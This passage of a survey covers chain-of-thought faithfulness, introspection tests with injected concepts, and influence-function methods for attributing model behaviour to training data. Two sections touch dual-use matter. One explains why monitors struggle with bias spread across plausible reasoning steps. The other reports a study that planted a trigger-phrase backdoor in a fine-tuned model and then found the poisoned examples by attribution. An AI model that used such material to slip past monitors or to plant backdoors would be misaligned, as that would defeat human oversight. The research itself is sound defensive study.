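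The tests give different results because they allow different responses to the change. RFEval lets the model correct the planted error in later text. Yu and colleagues require the replacement and the steps after it to differ in meaning from the originals, which prevents the model from writing the original step again. This is the same difference as between ablating GPT-2's name-mover heads with their backups free to respond and with the backups frozen. "Unfaithful" is a poor description of this model, since it read the planted error and explained why the error was wrong. It is more useful to report that the error changed the later reasoning but not the answer.

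### Influence through identical words

A chain of thought may pass on information through more than its words. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles. A proposer reasons privately and then makes a public statement, and a verifier reads the statement and responds. In the "masked" version, the verifier can't attend to the proposer's private text.

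Lorup replaces the private text with private text of the same length from another problem, while leaving every public word and the verifier's response unchanged. He then measures how much less likely the response becomes:

Δ = (average surprise with the replacement) − (average surprise with the original)

Here surprise is the negative logarithm of each token's probability. A positive Δ means the original private text made the response more likely. In the first comparison, Δ was positive in 54.4% of tests on the unmasked version and 13.6% on the masked version.

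Two simpler tests failed. The first looked for strings of words shared by the two roles, and it flagged leakage in 84% of cases in the masked version, often because both roles were using the same equations to solve the same problem. The second planted nonsense in the private text, but the verifier never repeated the nonsense, even when it could see the text.

In larger tests of three masked versions, the proposer's private text had a clear influence (Δ above 0.05) on the verifier in 23.6–39.3% of cases, even though the verifier could not read that text and the public words were identical. The model had computed its activations for the public words while attending to the private text, and the verifier could attend to those activations. When Lorup blocked this route, Δ became exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. He notes that the block partly guarantees this result, because it leaves no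 path from the replaced text to the response.

The result comes from closely related versions of one model and concerns the likelihood of a response the model had already written. It still matters for the hint experiments, because in a run with the hint, the activations for each word of the reasoning can carry information about the hint that the words themselves do not. Transplanting the words into an unhinted prompt makes the model recompute those activations without the hint, so the transplant measures only the influence carried by the words.

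### Reports about injected concepts

Models can also answer direct questions about their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for treating an answer as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on that state, and would have been different if the state had been different.
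- Internality: the state affects the description by a route that doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state before it reports it.

A model trained to output that it is a transformer gives an accurate description that isn't grounded, because it does not examine its own structure. A model that infers that it is thinking about bread because it has written about bread three times fails the internality condition. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard, comparing a model's description of its behaviour with its actual behaviour. A model could meet that standard by memorizing correct facts about itself, without any of the causal connections that Lindsey requires.

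To test grounding, Lindsey changes the model's internal state. For a word such as "bread", he records the model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. He then adds the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

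Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models tested reported one. Some failures show why it matters whether a model reports an injected thought before or after mentioning it. In one, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheatres in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred from its own words.

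In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for it. So the report depended on earlier activations, but it was still false, because the experimenter had chosen the word.

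### Objections and follow-ups

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, where injections across 40 combinations of layer and strength raised the logit for "yes" as much on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so the objection probably doesn't apply to that model.

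*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives further evidence that concept vectors do not work only by pushing Gemma3-27B's activations towards "yes". If they did, reversing a vector would push the activations towards "no". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the experimenters added the difference between the two concept vectors and when they added its reverse. Different vectors activated different features soon after the injection, and these features suppressed later "gate" features that normally favour "no".

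In the paper, resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their altered values into runs without an injection raised detection to at most 25.1%. The gates were therefore largely necessary for detection and partly sufficient. Resetting them had much less effect on how often the model named the concept when told that one had been injected, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%.

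Removing the direction that controls refusal raised the detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised the rate of false reports from 0% to 7.3%. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before that stage, the model claimed to detect injections whether or not there were any.

Another objection is that models detect that something is wrong without recognizing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which reviews their work, the models could detect an anomaly but often guessed a common word when asked to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald also tested a simpler explanation. Injecting "bread" may lead a model to expect text about bread, so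 the actual prompt looks strange and the model could report an anomaly by reacting to the text. They found that this might explain some detections but not all.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that detection can be accurate but questions whether the model represents its own state at all when it detects something. The network may respond to an irregularity in its activations and then report it, much as it would to an odd word in the prompt. The gate circuit fits this description well. Lindsey also says his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

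The internality condition has stronger support. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and no text was generated during the injection. The model therefore had no affected output to read, so any later detection had to depend on stored activations. The detection rate was 0.3% by default but rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

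Researchers can also train models to detect injections. Rivera and Africa reported 95.5% detection with no false positives in a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that such training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one. A trained model is still useful for checking a test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) fine-tuned a model to recognize injections in new directions and used it to confirm that the paper's test could detect this ability. Its tests of eight other models paired runs with sham interventions and included an observer that saw only the text. If the observer could guess the answer as well as the model, the model's report would not require access to its activations.

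All of these experiments concern a concept that researchers injected into the model. They show that an internal state can influence a report without that influence passing through written output. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, such as a model's account of why it rejected a job applicant, because those don't involve an injected concept.

### Monitoring written reasoning

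When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it named monitoring as a possible benefit of chains of thought. A 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at several leading AI developers, called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

Monitoring can work even when a chain of thought is an incomplete explanation, if the model has to write down the steps of a harmful plan to carry it out. Macar and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning is more revealing on tasks too complex for a model to complete without writing. The cases in the hint and résumé experiments are harder to monitor, because a small bias can spread over many sentences that each look reasonable.

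Resampling could expose such a bias, but Macar and colleagues think it takes too much computation for real-time use and is better suited to later analysis. Outside researchers also have trouble running these tests on commercial models. Han and colleagues found that the companies' systems often prevent users from editing the reasoning, for example by checking a digital signature. When the researchers put the flawed reasoning in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

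## The influence of training examples

The experiments described so far change something in a run and leave the model's weights unchanged. A training example acts earlier, by shaping the weights, so its influence depends on what a different training run would have produced. A developer might want to know which examples led a model to do something harmful, and the owner of a text might want payment if the text affected the model.

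### Leaving one example out

The most direct test of a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining: removing the example from the training data, training again and comparing the two models. This measures a total effect, because removing the example can also change how the rest of training proceeds. It takes a full training run for every example, so nobody can do it for all of a language model's training data.

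An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if training had given one example slightly more or less weight. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the method and its assumptions.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with weights θ on an example z. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z an extra weight ε:

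θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and setting ε = −1/n removes z completely. At the minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

We differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε = 0. With H for the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves, the result is:

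H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the rate at which the weights change as z gains weight. To estimate the effect of removing z, we multiply the rate by −1/n:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Researchers usually want the effect on a particular prediction, called the query q. By the chain rule:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helpful. Koh and Liang's original score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to z.

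### The mean of three numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change θ by −5/3, or about −1.67. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the original loss, and removing the 9 also removes a third of that curvature. Dividing −1.67 by the remaining two thirds gives the true change, −2.5. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it would be 0.1% too small.

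The error can be more serious for a prediction. Take 3 as the query. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the query's loss by −1.67, from 0.5 to −1.17, but a squared loss can't be negative. The true loss rises:

| Share of the 9's weight that remains | θ | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 3.44 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.125 |

Giving the 9 somewhat less weight moves θ towards 3, but removing it moves θ too far. Whether the 9 helps or harms this prediction therefore depends on the intervention. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreements in a simple classifier of clothing images. They computed the exact effects of removing training examples and of giving them more weight, and the two rankings of the examples still differed, so two methods can disagree even when both are accurate.

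### Why neural networks depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the resulting difference from retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: many sets of weights fit the data well, and retraining from the initial weights may reach a different one from continuing at the trained weights. The formula describes only the neighbourhood of the trained weights.
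- Proximity gap: H may have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal. This damping has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the trained weights.
- Non-convergence gap: developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining may then change the model partly because it trains for longer.
- Linearization error: the formula extends a straight line from a tiny change in weight to complete removal, as in the example above.
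- Solver error: H is too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate the calculation.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they are differences between the quantities being estimated, not mistakes in the estimate. The gaps caused most of the discrepancy in their neural networks. In a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. All five parts were small in logistic regression, a simpler model that meets the assumptions.

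### The proximal Bregman response function

Influence functions, they argue, approximate a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained weights, whether or not training has converged, and f(θ, x) the model's output on input x. The PBRF gives the weights θ that minimize:

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

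Here ε = 1/n corresponds to removing z. The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalizes changes to the weights. D is the Bregman divergence. For an output y, an original output yˢ and a correct answer t, it is:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t) · (y − yˢ)

With the squared loss from the example, this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the correct answer. It measures how far the model's predictions are from its own earlier predictions, even where those were wrong. This makes θˢ the best set of weights when ε = 0, so the PBRF excludes the effect of further training.

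In the example with 1, 2 and 9, setting λ = 1 gives a PBRF of θ = 3, a change of −1. The influence function with the same damping predicts a change of −5/(3 × 2) = −0.83, which is close to the PBRF's −1 but far from the −2.5 that retraining gives.

To compare the quantities in real networks, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table shows how well influence functions predicted these changes for networks that recognize handwritten digits, as a correlation where 1 is perfect:

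| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations based on 20 deletions are imprecise, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The PBRF has a clear advantage in every row, although its rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

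Bae and colleagues say the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is reasonable if someone will inspect the examples afterwards. But a developer who plans to delete data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining, and these correlations give little reason to trust influence functions for that.

### Redundant examples and groups

Leave-one-out retraining has a limitation of its own, even when researchers can afford it. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the label of the most similar text in its training data. Suppose the two most similar texts are identical copies labelled "toxic", and the next most similar is labelled "safe":

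| Training data | Predicted label |
|---|---|
| Both copies present | Toxic |
| Either copy removed | Toxic |
| Both copies removed | Safe |

When duplicate training examples together determine a predicted label, but removing any one of them would not change it, the label is overdetermined and each copy has a leave-one-out influence of zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy also lowers the performance of attribution methods for language models.

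Data Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, avoid this problem by averaging an example's effect over every possible order of adding the examples to the training data. Here, whichever copy comes first changes the label to "toxic", so each copy gets a value of ½. However, computing the values exactly requires training on every subset of the data.

Influence functions can also estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators by adding up the estimates for the individual examples. A sum can't represent interactions between examples. If a model needs two examples together to learn a behaviour, the sum counts their effect twice, as with the AND gate earlier.

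The sum can also be far too small. With the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 9, the mean is 5.25. The formula predicts a change of −0.94 for removing one 9 and therefore −1.88 for removing both. The true change is −3.75, twice as large. For a mean, the estimate falls short by exactly the share of the data removed, which is half here. Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network. As they removed more examples, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew.

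### Distributions over trained models

Training is partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, so the difference between a run that includes an example and a run that omits it reflects both the example's effect and chance.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models. For a measurement m, such as the loss on a query, they define:

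influence of z = Δ(distribution of m when training includes z, distribution of m when it does not)

Δ can be any measure of the difference between two distributions. It might be the difference between their means or variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the output is 0 in every run with z, but is −1 in half the runs without z and +1 in the other half. Removing z leaves the mean at 0, so z would seem irrelevant if we compared only the means. But the variance rises from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 1.

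In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the training point with the largest Wasserstein influence wasn't the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. They also used influence functions to find images of handwritten digits whose removal should make a network's results less variable, and confirmed the prediction by retraining.

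They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy but not broken. Suppose an output has a standard deviation of 1 between training runs, and removing an example shifts its mean by 0.01. For that shift to equal two standard errors, a researcher would need about 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Chance may therefore explain some of the weak correlations with retraining in Bae and colleagues' table.

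Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions that doesn't assume a single best set of weights. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows one training run and calculates how slightly changing how much an example counts would have altered each step. At every step, the method adjusts the accumulated effect for the curvature of the loss and adds the example's gradient if the example is in the current batch. In the original example, if θ is already at 4, the step size is 0.5 and every batch contains all three numbers, the accumulated effect of the 9 goes from 0 to −2.5, −3.75 and −4.375. It approaches −5, and dividing that by 3 gives the influence function's −1.67.

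Unrolled differentiation also provably approaches the influence function in neural networks, apart from directions in which the loss is flat. The proof requires, among other things, that the step size shrinks suitably and that the weights settle quickly enough into a local minimum. Under these conditions, applying the formula to many trained models shows roughly what models training without the example would produce. In a regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

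This result makes the warm-start gap less worrying for anyone interested in the whole distribution, because the formula doesn't have to predict which solution a new run will reach. But the result doesn't remove the linearization error, since both methods start from a tiny change in weight. The convergence condition also fits language models poorly, because developers rarely train them to a minimum.

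### A controlled evaluation

Retraining a language model thousands of times is impractical, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions in a different way. They controlled which sentences a model could learn a property from, and checked whether the method found those sentences:

1. Find the training sentences with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction or the two names that make up a fact.
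2. Train one model on all the data and another on the data without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank a large sample of the training sentences by their influence on each of these questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations of the Hessian. GradSim ignores curvature and measures only how similar two gradients are, TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. They also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model.

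To isolate the property, they scored each training sentence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its score on an incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". The results below are for the models with the most training data:

| Property | Example | Top-ten sentences with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
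| Word order in "wh" questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

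K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25 because the subtraction cancels every word the two test sentences share, leaving only the name of the answer. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

Most of the other high-ranking sentences were still related to the question. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to having scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight.

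The study found that high-scoring sentences are relevant on average but often lack the property itself. It examined what the sentences contain, but didn't remove the top-ranked ones and retrain the model to test their effect. A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may still have helped the model learn the fact. The low percentages for facts could therefore reflect either poor estimates or a wrong assumption about which sentences teach facts.

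The evidence that the removed sentences mattered is also much stronger for grammar than for facts. Removing the sentences with "anymore" and similar words lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to chance. Removing the sentences about facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points in the Common Corpus model and 3.2 in the Wikipedia model.

These small drops are the net result of larger changes in both directions. In the Common Corpus model, 52 of 601 facts went from right to wrong. The net drop of 3.7 points is only about 22 facts, so about 30 others must have gone from wrong to right. The same calculation for Wikipedia gives 261 facts lost and about 160 gained. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the absence of competing answers. For example, a model that has never read about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

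Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers trained each model only once, and the two models in each pair received their data in different orders. The second model may therefore have got some facts wrong for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences. Even a perfect attribution method would appear to fail on those facts. Training each model several times would show how often this happens.

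### Results in larger language models

Other studies of factual knowledge in language models have also had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a finding by Ruis and colleagues that, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

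Li and colleagues report a much more favourable result for a related method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor that made the model give a chosen wrong answer 80.9% of the time when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same phrase in harmless contexts, so searching for the phrase alone would not have identified the poisoned examples.

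The most successful method was TracIn, which compares the gradients of a training example and a query at several points during training and adds up the results. Of the 5% of examples it ranked highest, 94.7% were poisoned. After Li and colleagues removed the top 10% and retrained the model, the backdoor worked only about 5% of the time, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. The retraining result is stronger evidence of causal influence than the share of poisoned examples at the top of the ranking, because it tests the effect of removing them. Removing them as a group also avoids the problem of redundant copies.

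The poisoning result is weaker evidence for influence functions themselves, because TracIn follows the path of training and doesn't use the Hessian. TRAK, which does approximate curvature, scored only 0.193 out of a perfect 1 at ranking the poisoned examples, compared with 0.872 for TracIn and 0.105 for a random ranking. The planted examples also shared an unusual pattern and appeared in a small fine-tuning set, which probably made them easier to find than the many scattered sentences from which a model learns an ordinary fact.

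Methods with a Hessian have done better outside language models. When Li and colleagues gave 20% of the images in a training set the wrong label, an influence function found many of them, and removing the 10% of images it ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 2.21 percentage points. Using TracIn's ranking instead raised accuracy by 3.20 points, while removing random images lowered it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used influence scores to choose demonstrations for training robots. On a simulated benchmark, less than a third of the data was enough to match the best existing systems.

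*CUPID* estimates each demonstration's influence on whether the robot succeeds, rather than on prediction error. The choice of outcome also made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. TracIn scored 0.872 when the outcome was the logit of the answer, but 0.481 when it was the average loss over the whole response. In another test, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Scores based on the answer were good at detecting the wrong answers but poor at detecting the mismatched explanations, and scores based on the explanation did the reverse.

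Sindlinger and colleagues used the loss on the whole test sentence, which may partly explain their weak result for facts. They cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found examples related to general concepts in the query when they used the usual loss, but found the relevant examples more directly when they used an outcome based on the specific trait.
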